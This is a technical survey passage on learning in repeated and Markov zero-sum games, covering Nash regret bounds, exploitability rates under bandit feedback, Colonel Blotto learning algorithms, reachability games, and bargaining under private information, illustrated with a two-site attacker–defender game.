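Nash regret = T × v − (expected total payoff over T rounds).

Nash regret can be negative if the opponent plays badly. It never exceeds ordinary regret, because whatever the opponent played, some fixed action would have earned at least the game's value on average. An ordinary bandit algorithm therefore already keeps Nash regret to order √T.

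O'Donoghue, Lattimore and Osband (2020), in *Matrix games with bandit feedback*, studied a learner that also sees which action its opponent took. Such a learner can keep a separate estimate for every entry of the payoff table. Their main method is optimistic. It adds a bonus to each estimate, which shrinks like 1/√c once the players have landed on that entry c times, and then plays an equilibrium strategy of the inflated table. If the table has K entries and payoffs lie between 0 and 1, Nash regret is at most

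1 + 2√(KT log(2KT²)).

For a two-by-two game and a million rounds, this is about 0.02 a round.

The proof starts from the inflated table, whose entries are all at least as large as the true ones with high probability. Its value is therefore at least the true value. The learner's mixture would guarantee this value if the inflated table were correct, so the learner's expected shortfall in a round is at most the bonus on the entry where the players land. Over c visits to one entry, bonuses of order 1/√c add up to order √c. The total is largest when the T visits are spread evenly over the K entries, which gives K × √(T/K) = √(KT).

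In the worst case this is no improvement on an ordinary bandit algorithm, but the optimistic methods did better in simulations of random games. They also avoid a trap that catches Thompson sampling, a popular method that draws a random table from those still consistent with its observations and plays as if that table were the true one. O'Donoghue and colleagues give this example:

| | Opponent plays 1 | Opponent plays 2 |
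|---|---|---|
| Learner plays 1 | 1 or −1 | 0 |
| Learner plays 2 | 0 | −1 |

The learner knows every payoff except the top-left entry, which is equally likely to be 1 or −1. Suppose it is 1 and the opponent knows this. Action 1 is then better for the learner whatever the opponent does, so the opponent always plays action 2, and the learner never sees the missing entry. Thompson sampling therefore continues to sample −1 for that entry half the time, and when it does, it chooses between its two actions by a coin toss. As a result, it indefinitely plays action 2 in a quarter of all rounds and loses 1 each time.

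An optimistic learner assumes the entry is 1, always plays 1 and loses nothing. If the entry were −1, the opponent could profit from the learner's mistake only by playing 1, which would reveal the entry.

### From √T to log² T

The bound above covers the worst game for each number of rounds. In any one fixed game, Nash regret might grow more slowly. But Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff showed in *On the Limitations and Possibilities of Nash Regret Minimization* (2023, revised 2025) that standard methods can still have Nash regret of order √T. This holds for multiplicative weights, the optimistic method and playing an equilibrium of the estimated table.

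The two-site game shows why errors in the estimates reduce the attacker's payoff so much. An attacker that goes to A with probability 1/4 + ε, where ε is a small positive error, guarantees itself only 3/4 − ε. After t rounds, its estimates are typically off by about 1/√t, and so is its mixture. A defender that knows the game can exploit this error in every round, so the attacker's losses add up to about 2√T over T rounds.

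But the defender can do this only by closing A more than three quarters of the time. An attacker that sees the defender's actions will notice and shift towards B, where it earns more than the game's value until the defender stops. Maiti, Jamieson and Ratliff used such adjustments to reduce Nash regret to order log² T in two-by-two games. For larger games, they needed a noisy reading of the entire payoff table after every round.

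Zhang (September 2026) removed that requirement in *Polylogarithmic Nash Regret in Matrix Games with Bandit Feedback*. For every finite zero-sum game, there is a constant C such that Nash regret after T rounds is at most C(1 + log T)². The learner needs to see only its own payoff and the opponent's action. The bound holds even if the opponent knows the payoff table and the learner's current mixture.

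The main difficulty is that the opponent decides which columns of the payoff table the learner sees. The opponent can withhold an action for a million rounds and then use it. Zhang's algorithm handles this by assigning the highest possible payoff to every entry it has seen fewer than h times.

Suppose the attacker in the two-site game has never seen the defender close B. It assumes high payoffs in the column for closing B, and in the other column, going to B yields 1 and going to A yields 0. It therefore goes to B every time and gets 1 per round, which is more than the game's value of 3/4. The defender can stop this only by closing B, and each time it does, the attacker learns something about the payoffs it had assumed.

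If payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the learner gets at most 2 less than it assumed on each visit to a filled-in entry. After h visits, the real average replaces the assumption, so the total shortfall in a table with K entries is at most 2Kh. The algorithm sets h in proportion to the squared logarithm of the planned number of rounds. For a two-by-two game and 65,536 rounds, h is about 5,000 and the bound on the shortfall is about 40,000, or 0.6 a round, which is almost useless. For 4.3 billion rounds, the bound is only about 142,000, which is negligible per round.

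With the table filled in, the algorithm repeats the following steps:

1. It finds the mixtures that are nearly optimal for the table and picks one well inside that set, which leaves room to adjust in every useful direction even if the game has several equilibria.
2. It works out which small changes to the mixture would earn more against each of the opponent's actions. It starts with the columns it knows best and allows larger changes where its estimates are less certain.
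3. After each round, it shifts the mixture slightly towards what does better against the action that the opponent just took.
4. When the number of visits to an entry reaches h, 2h, 4h and so on, it rebuilds everything from the new averages.

A rough calculation shows where the log² T comes from. Once the learner has seen the relevant entries about c times, its errors are of order √(log T / c). Without adjustments, it could lose that much in every round. With the adjustments, the extra earnings from the opponent's lopsided play offset all of this loss except about the square of the error, which is (log T)/c. Over the roughly c rounds until the next rebuilding, the remaining losses add up to about log T. The algorithm rebuilds about log T times, so the total is of order log² T.

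No single constant C works for all games, so the result does not replace the √T bound for a learner with only a limited number of rounds.

### What seeing the opponent is worth

Zhang also reports results by Ito and colleagues from 2026 on learners that face an arbitrary opponent. Together with the new theorem, they give this picture for a fixed game:

| What the learner sees | Games | Nash regret |
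|---|---|---|
| Its own payoffs | All finite games | √T, which no algorithm can beat |
| Its own payoffs | Games with an equilibrium in single actions where any switch hurts the player who makes it | log T |
| Its own payoffs and the opponent's actions | Games where the learner has an optimal strategy without randomizing | log T |
| Its own payoffs and the opponent's actions | All finite games | log² T |

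The first row holds even if the learner knows the game is one of a few two-by-two games. An opponent can stay within about 1/√T of the mixture that gives both of the learner's actions the same expected payoff. If the learner sees only noisy payoffs, it cannot tell from T rounds which side of that mixture the opponent is on. It therefore doesn't know which action to favor, and it loses about 1/√T a round, or √T in total. If it also sees the opponent's actions, it can work out the payoff table entry by entry, whatever mixture the opponent uses.

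### Why playing the equilibrium takes longer

For a defender that learns on the job, the exploitability gap of the strategies actually played matters more than Nash regret, which can be low even when the learner's strategy is not close to equilibrium. The exploitability gap can shrink as fast as 1/T when players see what every action would have earned. Fiegel and colleagues showed that it shrinks much more slowly when players see only the payoffs of the actions they take (bandit feedback) and neither communicate nor see each other's actions (uncoupled learning).

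Their proof uses a two-by-two game in which the first player wins or loses each round. Its chances of losing are:

| | Second player plays 1 | Second player plays 2 |
|---|---|---|
| First player plays 1 | 2/3 − ε | 1/3 + ε |
| First player plays 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The number ε is small and may be positive or negative. The second player's only equilibrium strategy is a coin toss, whatever ε is. The first player should play 1 with probability 1/(2 − 6ε), which is about 59% if ε is 0.05 and 43% if it is −0.05. The first player therefore has to learn the sign of ε to find its equilibrium strategy.

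If the second player plays well by tossing a fair coin, however, the first player loses half the time with either action, whether ε is positive or negative. Its results then contain no information about ε, so it cannot learn from them how to play well.

The first player can learn only when the second deviates. If the second player plays 1 with probability 1/2 + δ, the first player's chance of losing with action 1 is

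1/2 + δ/3 − 2δε.

Changing the sign of ε changes this chance by 4δε, and detecting a difference of that size takes on the order of 1/(δε)² rounds. But the deviation δ adds to the exploitability gap, and so does not knowing the sign when ε is large. If the gap has to stay below g in every round, δ can be at most of order g, and the first player must be able to detect an ε of order g. This takes about 1/g⁴ rounds, so after t rounds the gap cannot be smaller than order t^(−1/4).

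This limit does not apply to average strategies, because the second player can deviate by any amount in individual rounds as long as its deviations cancel out. With δ of order 1, the first player needs only about 1/g² rounds.

The limit of t^(−1/4) applies to guarantees that hold with high probability, and to the root-mean-square gap, which gives large gaps extra weight. If only the *expected* gap matters, the players can explore boldly but rarely. Exploring with probability g adds about g to the expected gap and provides as much information as g × t bold rounds, so the first player can detect an ε of order g once g × t × g² is about 1. Solving for g gives a rate of t^(−1/3).

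Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to 0.01 takes the following number of rounds:

| Rate | Where it applies | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| t^(−1/2) | Average strategies | 10,000 |
| t^(−1/3) | Strategies actually played, expected gap | 1 million |
| t^(−1/4) | Strategies actually played, with high probability | 100 million |
| t^(−1/8) | The first guarantee for strategies actually played | 10¹⁶ |

The guarantee in the last row dates from 2023, according to *Efficient Uncoupled Learning Dynamics* (2026). That paper reaches t^(−1/4) for a broader class of games, but its players must observe the average payoff of their mixtures instead of the payoff of a single action.

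### Algorithms that reach the limit

Fiegel and colleagues matched their own lower bound with two algorithms. In the simpler one, the players explore in round t with probability 1/√t, which means they run one more step of an ordinary bandit algorithm. Otherwise, they play the average strategies that the bandit algorithm has produced so far. By round 100 million, they have explored about 20,000 times and explore about once every 10,000 rounds. The error in their averages is about one over the square root of the number of exploring rounds, which is of order t^(−1/4). Exploration adds about the same amount to the root-mean-square gap.

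This settles what is possible, but it is an awkward way to play. The players must explore in the same rounds, so they need to share a random number at the start. They also have to compute averages, which learners who want their actual strategies to converge are often trying to avoid.

The other algorithm adds a small penalty of strength τ for moving away from the uniform mixture. The penalized game has exactly one equilibrium, and the players approach it faster when τ is larger. But this equilibrium differs from the original one, which can add a term of order τ to the gap, and noise adds an error of order 1/(τ√T). The two terms are of the same order when τ is T^(−1/4), which gives the optimal rate. However, the players have to fix τ in advance, so the guarantee holds only near the planned final round T.

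The same team removed these drawbacks in *Optimal last-iterate convergence in matrix games with bandit feedback using the log-barrier* (Fiegel, Ménard and colleagues, 2026). Their method uses a penalty equal to minus the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities. This penalty grows without limit as any probability approaches zero, which keeps the estimates from becoming too erratic. Its strength falls at a rate close to t^(−1/4). With high probability, the gap is of order t^(−1/4) in every round, apart from a logarithmic factor. The players don't need a shared random number or a planned end. The constants in the proof are large, but Fiegel and colleagues expect smaller ones to work in practice.

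The limit disappears if the players see each other's actions. In the game with the unknown ε, the first player can keep a separate record for each of the four entries, so the second player can no longer hide anything by tossing a fair coin. Hait, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence for Zero-Sum Games with Bandit Feedback and Opponent Actions*, proved that actual play can approach equilibrium at a rate of t^(−1/2) in this setting, with high probability. They point out that a defender often sees which targets an attacker has probed.

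Even with this information, the players can't simply discard actions that look bad, as a single learner facing a row of slot machines could. Hait and colleagues illustrate this with the following table of the first player's losses, where ε is small, positive and unknown:

| | Second plays 1 | Second plays 2 | Second plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First plays 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| First plays 2 | 1 | 0 | −ε |
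| First plays 3 | 0 | ε | 0 |

If both play 3, the gap is 2ε. To learn its size, they have to see an entry that contains ε, so one of them has to play 2 while the other plays 3. That pair of actions has a gap of more than 1. If the players abandoned action 2 early, they would never learn how good action 3 is.

A simple method is to play the equilibrium of the estimated table and mix in a little uniform exploration. Hait and colleagues could guarantee only a rate of t^(−1/4) for this method. Their own algorithm works in periods that double in length. At the start of each period, both players solve the estimated game with a logarithmic penalty like the one above, and they keep the resulting mixtures until the period ends. In experiments on security games, this algorithm converged faster than both uniform exploration and methods that ignore the opponent's actions.

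These results on actual play assume that both players run the same algorithm. Zhang's theorem on Nash regret holds against any opponent, but it doesn't guarantee that the learner's mixture will converge.

### Learning to fight over many fields

A general bandit algorithm with N actions has regret of order √(NT) over T rounds, and no algorithm can do better without knowing more about the structure of the payoffs. In the Colonel Blotto game, there are four trillion ways to divide 100 soldiers among ten fields, and a learner that treated each one as a separate action would need trillions of rounds to learn anything useful.

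Vu, Loiseau and Silva (2019), in *Combinatorial Bandits for Sequential Learning in Colonel Blotto Games*, studied a learner that divides m soldiers among n fields in every round. The fields have fixed values that add up to 1, but the learner does not know them. After each round it sees only the total value of the fields it lost, not which fields those were or where the opponent sent its soldiers.

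The learner can use the fact that its loss is a sum over the fields. Vu and colleagues represent each division as a path through a layered graph. A point in layer i represents the total number of soldiers assigned to the first i fields, and a link to the next layer represents the number assigned to the next field. With three soldiers and three fields, for instance, the division (2, 0, 1) is the path whose running total goes from 0 to 2, stays at 2, and ends at 3. For 100 soldiers and ten fields, the graph has about four trillion paths but only 41,410 links.

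The learner gives each link a weight, and the weight of a path is the product of the weights of its links. When a link's estimated loss goes up, its weight goes down, as in multiplicative weights. To draw a path with probability proportional to its weight, the learner first works backwards through the graph and computes H(u), the total weight of all paths from point u to the end. It then starts at the beginning and moves from each point u to a next point v with probability

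(weight of the link from u to v) × H(v)/H(u).

This takes a number of steps proportional to the number of links, so the learner never has to list the paths.

Estimating the loss on each link from a single total is harder. The algorithm must track how often each pair of links appears on the same path, which takes order n²m⁴ steps per round. Its regret bound is of order n√(T/λ), where λ measures how well the learner's exploration separates the effects of different links. If the learner explores by choosing paths uniformly at random, λ can be as small as one over the number of paths, which makes the bound useless. Vu and colleagues therefore searched by computer for better ways to explore. With five soldiers, ten fields and 100,000 rounds, the method they found reduced the actual regret by 38%.

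Maiti, Fan and colleagues (2025) eliminated λ in *Efficient Near-Optimal Algorithm for Online Shortest Paths in Directed Acyclic Graphs*. For a graph with E links and P paths, their algorithm's regret is of order √(ET log P), up to logarithmic factors in E. This bound is close to the best possible for graphs in general, and it holds with high probability even if the opponent reacts to the learner's choices. One main step is adding shortcuts that replace long stretches of the original graph, so that no path needs more than about log P links. For 100 soldiers and ten fields, ignoring constants and smaller factors, the bound is roughly 1,300√T, compared with 2 million √T for an algorithm that treats every division of the soldiers separately.

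This algorithm runs in polynomial time, but Kontogiannis and colleagues consider it impractical because some of its steps take so much computation. They don't use the graph and describe a division by listing how many soldiers each field gets. With 100 soldiers and ten fields, this takes only 1,010 yes-or-no entries.

To add up the weights of all the divisions, they write a polynomial for each field in which the coefficient of zˢ is the weight of sending s soldiers there. The coefficient of zᵐ in the product of these polynomials is the total weight of all divisions of m soldiers. With two fields and two soldiers, for example, the coefficient of z² in (a₀ + a₁z + a₂z²)(b₀ + b₁z + b₂z²) is a₀b₂ + a₁b₁ + a₂b₀, which has one term for each possible division.

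The three algorithms compare as follows:

| Algorithm | Regret after T rounds | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Vu and colleagues | n√(T/λ), where λ can be tiny | n²m⁴ per round |
| Maiti and colleagues | √(ET log P) | Polynomial but impractical |
| Kontogiannis and colleagues | n²m^(2/3)T^(2/3) | About (nm)^2.4 per round |

Ignoring constants, a round with 100 soldiers and ten fields takes about 10 billion steps with the 2019 algorithm and 13 million with the one in the last row. But the latter learns more slowly. Its regret grows like T^(2/3) instead of √T, so halving the average regret takes eight times as many rounds instead of four. Its guarantee also applies only after about 80 million rounds in this example. If both sides use it in a zero-sum Blotto game, their average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

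A learner may also have to make a single stock of soldiers last through all the rounds, as in *Online Learning in Budget-Constrained Dynamic Colonel Blotto Games* (Leon and Etesami, 2021). The paper's algorithm runs two learners against each other. One chooses divisions using the method of Vu and colleagues, while the other in effect penalizes the first for each soldier it uses, which discourages it from using them up too early. Regret per round still goes to zero, but only against an opponent that draws its divisions from a fixed distribution.

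Better feedback helps in Blotto too. If the learner sees its loss on each field separately, the time that Kontogiannis and colleagues' method needs to come within ε of equilibrium falls from about m^4.4 n^8.4/ε³ to m²n⁴/ε². *Path Planning Problems with Side Observations* (2019) explains that even learning only who won each field reveals a good deal about divisions the learner did not try. A side that wins a field with five soldiers knows that six would also have won, and a side that loses with five knows that four would have lost. A tie reveals exactly how many soldiers the opponent sent.

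## What can be learned when one agent can close off parts of the game?

The learners in the previous section repeated the same one-round game, so they could try any action in any round. In a Markov game, a player learns about a state only when the game is in that state, so an opponent that keeps the player out of some states also limits what the player can learn.

### When every state keeps coming back

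Zhang's October 2026 work gives the fastest known rate for two players learning an unknown zero-sum Markov game without restarts. Each player sees the current state, its own actions and its own payoffs, but not the other's actions. If both use Zhang's algorithm, the exploitability gap of the strategies they actually play shrinks at a rate of t^(−1/4), apart from logarithmic factors. This matches the limit for one-round games. The best earlier rate under the same conditions was slightly slower than t^(−1/9). Ignoring constants, reducing the gap to 0.1 takes 10,000 rounds at the new rate and a billion at the old one.

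At each state, the players learn a one-round game whose payoffs combine the immediate payoff with an estimate of what the next state is worth. Changing the estimate for one state changes the games at others, so the algorithm keeps all the estimates fixed until play has visited every state at least once. It then adjusts them slightly and repeats the process.

This works only if the tours end, so Zhang assumes that the expected time to get from any state to any other is at most L, whichever fixed policies the two players follow. For a given gap, the bound on the number of rounds grows in proportion to L.

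This assumption fails even in a game with three states. The attacker from the opening section is outside, in site A or in site B. Each round outside, it chooses a site and the defender closes one of the two. After a round inside a site, the attacker goes back outside. If the defender closes A every time, the attacker never reaches A, so no finite L exists. The assumption fails even though the defender's gate reopens after each round, because it must hold for every policy, including always closing A. It also fails if the attacker always chooses B.

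The assumption can be restored only by chance events that neither player controls. Suppose that in each round the attacker spends outside, it has probability δ of ending up in A by accident, and the same probability of ending up in B, whatever either player does. The longest expected journey is then from B to A, when the attacker always heads for B and the defender always closes A. This journey takes 2/δ rounds on average, which is 200 for δ = 0.01 and 2,000 for δ = 0.001, and the guarantee no longer holds at δ = 0.

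Without such accidents, an attacker using Zhang's algorithm against a defender that always closes A never completes its first tour. It keeps adjusting its choices, but its estimates of what the states are worth stay at their starting values. If both players use the algorithm, they give every action some small probability, so they still visit A occasionally, though no rate has been proven.

### Learning to reach a target

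Zhang's game discounts future payoffs, so events in the distant future hardly matter. Reachability games don't discount payoffs, which makes them hard to learn even for a single agent. In *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct"), the learner must have a nearly optimal strategy with high probability after a certain number of practice steps. That number may depend on the number of states and actions, the allowed error and the allowed chance of failure, but not on the unknown transition probabilities.

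When the goal is to reach a target, no fixed amount of practice is enough for every game. Suppose an agent stands at a locked door with two levers. Each pull of one lever opens the door with probability δ, and each pull of the other jams it for good with probability δ. Otherwise nothing happens. An agent that knows the right lever gets through with probability 1, because it can pull as often as it likes, and an agent that settles on the wrong lever never gets through. For any number N of practice pulls, let δ be 1/(100N). Then, with probability at least 99%, the agent sees nothing happen during practice and has to guess. With a deadline or a discount factor, the guess would barely matter, because such rare events would have little effect on the payoff.

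An opponent can make learning impossible in a simpler way. *PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) describes a game in which the blocker moves first and one of its moves leads straight to the target. No sensible blocker would make this move when the result counts, but it can do so in every practice run. The runner then wins each practice run after one step and learns nothing about the rest of the game.

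Asadi and colleagues therefore assume that both players want to learn during practice. The players take turns, and each sees the state only on its own turn. They do not see each other's moves, and they run separate algorithms that do not communicate. During practice, each player counts reaching an unexplored position of its own as a success, in addition to reaching its normal goal. One run can be a success for both players, so practice is no longer a zero-sum game.

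Rare events remain a problem, which Asadi and colleagues handle by bounding a quantity they call the expected conditional distance. For each blocker strategy, they consider the runner's best reply that reaches the target fastest on average, counting only the runs that get there. The expected conditional distance is the largest of these average times over all blocker strategies.

A game in which the blocker is tempted to stall illustrates the definition. The runner moves first and can either gamble, reaching the target with probability 0.9 and otherwise losing, or pass the move to the blocker. The blocker can then gamble, which lets the runner through with probability 0.8, or stall, which lets the runner through with probability 0.001 per step. If time is unlimited, stalling eventually lets the runner through for certain, so the blocker should gamble. If only 100 steps remain, stalling lets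 the runner through less than 10% of the time. Stalling is the better choice when fewer than about 1,600 steps remain.

Practice runs must therefore be long enough to show that stalling fails. Several simpler definitions of distance give 1 or 2 for this game, because they let a player choose the move that ends the game quickly. The definition Asadi and colleagues chose gives 1,001, the average time the runner needs against a blocker that always stalls. If the distance is at most D and the allowed error is ε, runs of 2(D + 1)/ε steps are long enough. For ε = 0.1, that is 20,040 steps in this example.

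With S states and A actions, the total number of practice steps is then at most of order

S³ × A × D⁷/ε¹⁰,

apart from a logarithmic factor. This is the first polynomial bound for such games, but it is far from practical. Halving the error multiplies the bound by about 1,000. The stalling game has four states and two actions, and its bound is about 10³³ steps even without the constants. The players also have to know a limit on D in advance. Games with simultaneous moves, such as Purgatory, are outside the theorem, and Asadi and colleagues leave them as an open problem.

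### One learner in control of both sides

He and Parker allow simultaneous moves and payoffs that are not zero-sum, but they let a single learner choose both players' actions during practice. The learner knows which transitions are possible but must estimate their probabilities. It returns a pair of strategies that is close to an equilibrium from *every* state, or in some cases proves that no exact equilibrium exists.

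To do this, it needs enough visits to every combination of a state and a pair of actions. For each combination, find the highest probability with which the two players could reach it in one run if they worked together, assuming the least favourable transition probabilities. Let p be the smallest of these numbers. He and Parker's bound on the number of practice runs is of order

H⁴ × S² × A/(p × ε²),

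where H is the length of a run and A is the number of action pairs. If p falls to a tenth of its value, the bound rises tenfold. For comparison, a 99% chance of at least one visit to a given combination takes 44 runs if each run gets there with probability 0.1, and 459 runs if the probability is 0.01.

When obstacles come in a row, the probabilities of getting past them multiply. If the only way to a room leads through three doors, and each opens with probability 1/10, then the chance p of a visit is at most 1/1,000. A rival that refused to cooperate could reduce that chance to zero. The learner avoids this only because it controls both sides.

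He and Parker also measured how much it helps to steer play towards combinations the learner has rarely seen. In a game of delayed coordination, where the useful states are hard to reach, the learner needed 43 million runs with steering and 730 million when it picked actions at random. In a traffic game, where play reached the relevant states easily, it needed 6.9 million runs with steering and 7.0 million at random.

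### Earning the value without seeing every state

In *Online Learning in Unknown Markov Games*, Tian, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved that a learner can earn nearly the value of the game against any opponent, even one that blocks exploration. The result needs no assumption about which states the learner can reach. The game is played for K episodes of H steps each, restarting after every episode. The learner sees its payoffs and the states but not the opponent's actions, so it can never work out the transition probabilities. Its Nash regret (the shortfall from the value of the game) still grows only like K^(2/3).

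At first, the algorithm assumes that every state is worth the highest possible payoff. At each state, it runs an ordinary bandit algorithm whose reward is the immediate payoff plus the estimated worth of the next state. It uses the estimate for a state only when play arrives there, so a wrong estimate does no harm if the opponent never lets play reach that state.

The value of the game already allows for everything an opponent might do, including blocking. Suppose site A contains two safes, one holding 3 and the other empty, and the attacker has time to open only one. Site B is worth 1, as before. An attacker that knew the right safe would face the original two-site game, whose value is 3/4. If the defender closes A in every episode, the attacker never sees the safes, but it soon learns to go to B and collects 1 per episode, which is more than the value.

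This attacker is far from equilibrium. If the defender closed B instead, the attacker would get a payoff of zero, at least until it changed its strategy, so the exploitability gap measured from the start of an episode is 1. The attacker also cannot compute its equilibrium mixture, because that depends on the value of A.

As in the one-round game, the defender can hurt this attacker only by closing B, but then the attacker starts going to A and finds out what the safes contain. So in games that restart, keeping a learner out of a state prevents it from finding the equilibrium, but need not reduce its payoff below what it can guarantee.

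Later results on Nash regret confirm this. *Near-Optimal $\sqrt{K}$-Regret for Online Learning in Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reduced the regret from K^(2/3) to √K, again for any opponent and without a reachability condition. Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, this lowers the regret from 10,000 to 1,000. *Learning Zero-Sum Simultaneous-Move Markov Games Using Function Approximation and Correlated Equilibrium* (2020) had already achieved √K for learners that see the opponent's actions.

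Hidden actions are a problem because an opponent can make a state look harmless and then change its behaviour there. Suppose a learner visits a state in each of a million episodes, losing nothing there in the first 990,000 and 1 in each of the last 10,000. An estimate that averages over all visits rises only to 0.01. Over those last 10,000 episodes, the estimated losses total about 50, while the actual losses total 10,000. Giving recent visits more weight corrects the estimate sooner but makes it noisier, because it rests on less data. Liu and colleagues proved that one standard method of this kind, with its settings fixed in advance, cannot do better than K^(2/3).

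Their algorithm keeps a large collection of guesses, each assigning a value to every state, and scores each guess by how well it accounts for whole episodes. In every episode, it allows for all possible transition probabilities, since the data contain no information about actions the opponent has never used. The number of guesses grows exponentially with the number of states, and can reach 10⁶⁷ with ten states, five steps and a million episodes. The theorem settles how much data the learner needs, but no one yet has a practical algorithm that achieves √K in the worst case.

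The same team's earlier paper, *Online Learning for Uninformed Markov Games* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), introduced a stricter benchmark, which the new algorithm also meets. This benchmark is the value of the game when the opponent is limited to the policies it actually used. For a defender that always closes A, the value is 1 instead of 3/4, so a learner has to exploit the open site to meet the benchmark. The earlier algorithm is efficient, and its regret against this benchmark is of order √(nK) if the opponent uses n different policies one after another.

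Two players can find an approximate equilibrium without any condition on reachability if both follow algorithms designed for the purpose. Tian and colleagues report that the best such method at the time needed a number of episodes of order S(A + B)/ε², where A and B are the numbers of actions available to the two players and H is held fixed. He and Parker's bound contains the extra factor 1/p because they require an equilibrium from every state. The method that Tian and colleagues report measures the gap from equilibrium only from the start of an episode. A state that play can reach at most once in a thousand episodes therefore has little effect on the result, and the players do not need to know it well.

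### Why the best fixed policy is out of reach

Against a weak opponent, a player can aim for more than the value of the game. *Learning Markov Games with Adversarial Opponents* (Liu, Wang and Jin, 2022) gives the example of a rock-paper-scissors opponent that plays rock for the first half of the games and paper for the second. The equilibrium mixture breaks even on average, but a player that always chose paper would win the first half and draw the rest. In one-round games, a no-regret algorithm does nearly as well as the best fixed action.

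In Markov games this is impossible in general, because the opponent also influences which states the learner sees. The proof by Tian and colleagues uses a kind of combination lock. In each of H steps, the learner makes one of two moves, and it gets a payoff at the end only if every move was right. One fixed policy gets the payoff every time. But the opponent randomly scrambles the states the learner passes through, anew in each episode, so the learner can't tell right moves from wrong ones along the way. It can only try one combination after another, and with 30 steps there are about a billion.

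As a result, regret against the best fixed policy is at least of order √(2ᴴK), or K if that is smaller. The learner may still have no Nash regret. The opponent also controls the payoffs and could withhold them all, so the value of the game guarantees the learner nothing.

Seeing the opponent's actions does not remove the obstacle. Liu, Wang and Jin proved that regret can still be exponential in H if the opponent follows one fixed policy that depends on everything that has happened in the episode. The same is true if the opponent picks at random in each episode from only H policies that depend only on the current state. Regret falls to order √K if the opponent reveals its whole policy after each episode and the benchmark is the best policy that depends only on the current state, though the computation can still be intractable.

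### Mistakes that last

In all these results on regret, a learner that chooses badly starts afresh in the next episode. Without restarts, a single choice can determine everything that follows. Suppose the defender whose gate stays shut once closed does not know that site A is worth 3 and site B is worth 1. It has to close one of them in the first round, and it then loses 1 in every later round if it closed A, or 3 if it closed B. If it chooses by coin toss, it loses on average 1 more in each of those rounds than if it had known the values. A defender that chose wrong finds out in the second round but cannot correct the mistake. If the game restarted after every two rounds, it could close the right site from the first restart on.

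Results for endless play therefore have to assume that players can return to states they have left. According to *Bayesian Learning in Episodic Zero-Sum Games* (2026), earlier studies of regret in endless Markov games assume a finite *diameter*, a limit on the expected time it takes to get from one state to another. Its own results are for short episodes and do not need this assumption. Zhang's L is an especially strict limit of this kind because it must hold for every pair of policies.

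Restarting the game is not enough for the learner to recover from a mistake if the opponent remembers earlier episodes. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies *policy regret*, which compares the learner's payoff with what it would have earned by using one policy from the beginning, accounting for how the opponent would have responded to that policy. Suppose an opponent secretly picks one of the learner's policies. If the learner uses this policy in the first episode, the opponent lets it into the valuable states from then on. Otherwise, the opponent shuts it out for good. The learner cannot know which policy to start with, and a wrong guess lowers its payoff in every later episode.

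Nguyen-Tang and Arora proved that policy regret can grow in proportion to the number of episodes T against an opponent with unlimited memory. They then restricted the opponent step by step:

| How the opponent chooses its policy | Policy regret after T episodes |
|---|---|
| It can react to everything the learner has done | Order T in the worst case |
| It reacts only to the learner's last few policies, by a rule that may change | At least √(T(SA)ᴴ) in the worst case |
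| It reacts only to the last few policies, by a fixed rule | At least Aᴴˢ in the worst case (or T, if smaller) |
| It also responds similarly to similar policies | Order √T |

The exponential terms are large even in small games. With two actions, five states and five steps, Aᴴˢ is about 34 million. If the opponent's fixed rule can respond differently to every policy, the learner may have to try them all. When similar policies get similar responses, each trial also gives the learner information about policies it has not tried.

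## What happens to a bargain when the parties must learn what is at stake?

A learner that misjudges a fight can often correct itself in the next one, but bargainers have to judge the fight before it happens, because the split they agree on depends on what each side would get if the talks failed. In the bargains discussed so far, both sides knew these fallbacks exactly.

In the two-site game, suppose a fight costs the attacker 0.5, as before, but costs the defender either 0.5 or 1.5, and only the defender knows which. The attacker names a payment, and the defender either pays it or fights. In a fight, the defender loses an average of 0.75 on top of the cost of fighting, so it will pay up to 1.25 if its cost is low and 2.25 if its cost is high.

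The attacker can ask for 1.25 and be sure of getting it. If it asks for 2.25 instead, only a high-cost defender pays, and a low-cost defender fights, which leaves the attacker with 0.25. If the defender's cost is high with probability h, the larger demand brings in

2.25h + 0.25(1 − h) = 0.25 + 2h

on average. This is more than 1.25 when h is above 1/2. With h = 0.6, the attacker asks for 2.25 and the two sides fight 40% of the time. Each of these fights destroys 1, although the attacker and the low-cost defender would both have preferred any payment between 0.25 and 1.25.

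The defender cannot prevent the fight by announcing that its cost is low. A high-cost defender would announce the same thing, since it would save 1 if the attacker believed it, so the attacker has no reason to believe the announcement. Fearon counts this among his main explanations for war between rational states, which have private information about their strength and resolve and can gain by misstating it.

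When an attacker bargains with the same defender more than once, it can learn the defender's cost of fighting, which gives the defender a reason to hide that cost. Suppose the sides bargain twice and the attacker never observes what a fight costs the defender. A high-cost defender that pays 2.25 the first time reveals its cost and must pay 2.25 again, for a total loss of 4.5. If the defender could convince the attacker that its cost was low by refusing to pay, it would lose 2.25 in the fight and then pay only 1.25 in the second bargain, for a total of 3.5.

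In equilibrium, high-cost defenders therefore refuse just often enough that the attacker considers both costs equally likely after a refusal. The larger demand then succeeds in the first bargain with probability 2h − 1 instead of h, which is 60% instead of 80% when h = 0.8. The attacker therefore makes this demand only if h is above 3/4. Otherwise it asks for 1.25 and learns nothing about the defender's cost.

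### Deals that no procedure can always find

The fights in this example happen because the attacker sets the terms. If a rule fixed the payment at 0.75, the attacker's average take in a fight, both sides would prefer the payment to a fight, whatever their costs. The attacker would get less than 0.75 from a fight after subtracting its own costs, and the defender would lose more than 0.75.

For other kinds of private information, no rule works every time. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a seller who owns one indivisible object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to them but not what it is worth to the other, and neither minds risk. Their theorem has four further conditions:

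- The two values are independent, and each can fall anywhere within its own range.
- The ranges overlap, so a sale is sometimes worthwhile and sometimes not.
- Both take part voluntarily, so each must expect not to lose, given their own value.
- Nobody else adds money to the deal.

Under these conditions, no bargaining procedure has an equilibrium in which the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more than the seller does. The theorem applies to every procedure because a mediator can imitate any of them. The two sides tell the mediator their values, and the mediator carries out the strategies they would have used. If those strategies were an equilibrium, neither side gains by lying to the mediator, so it is enough to study procedures in which both sides tell the truth.

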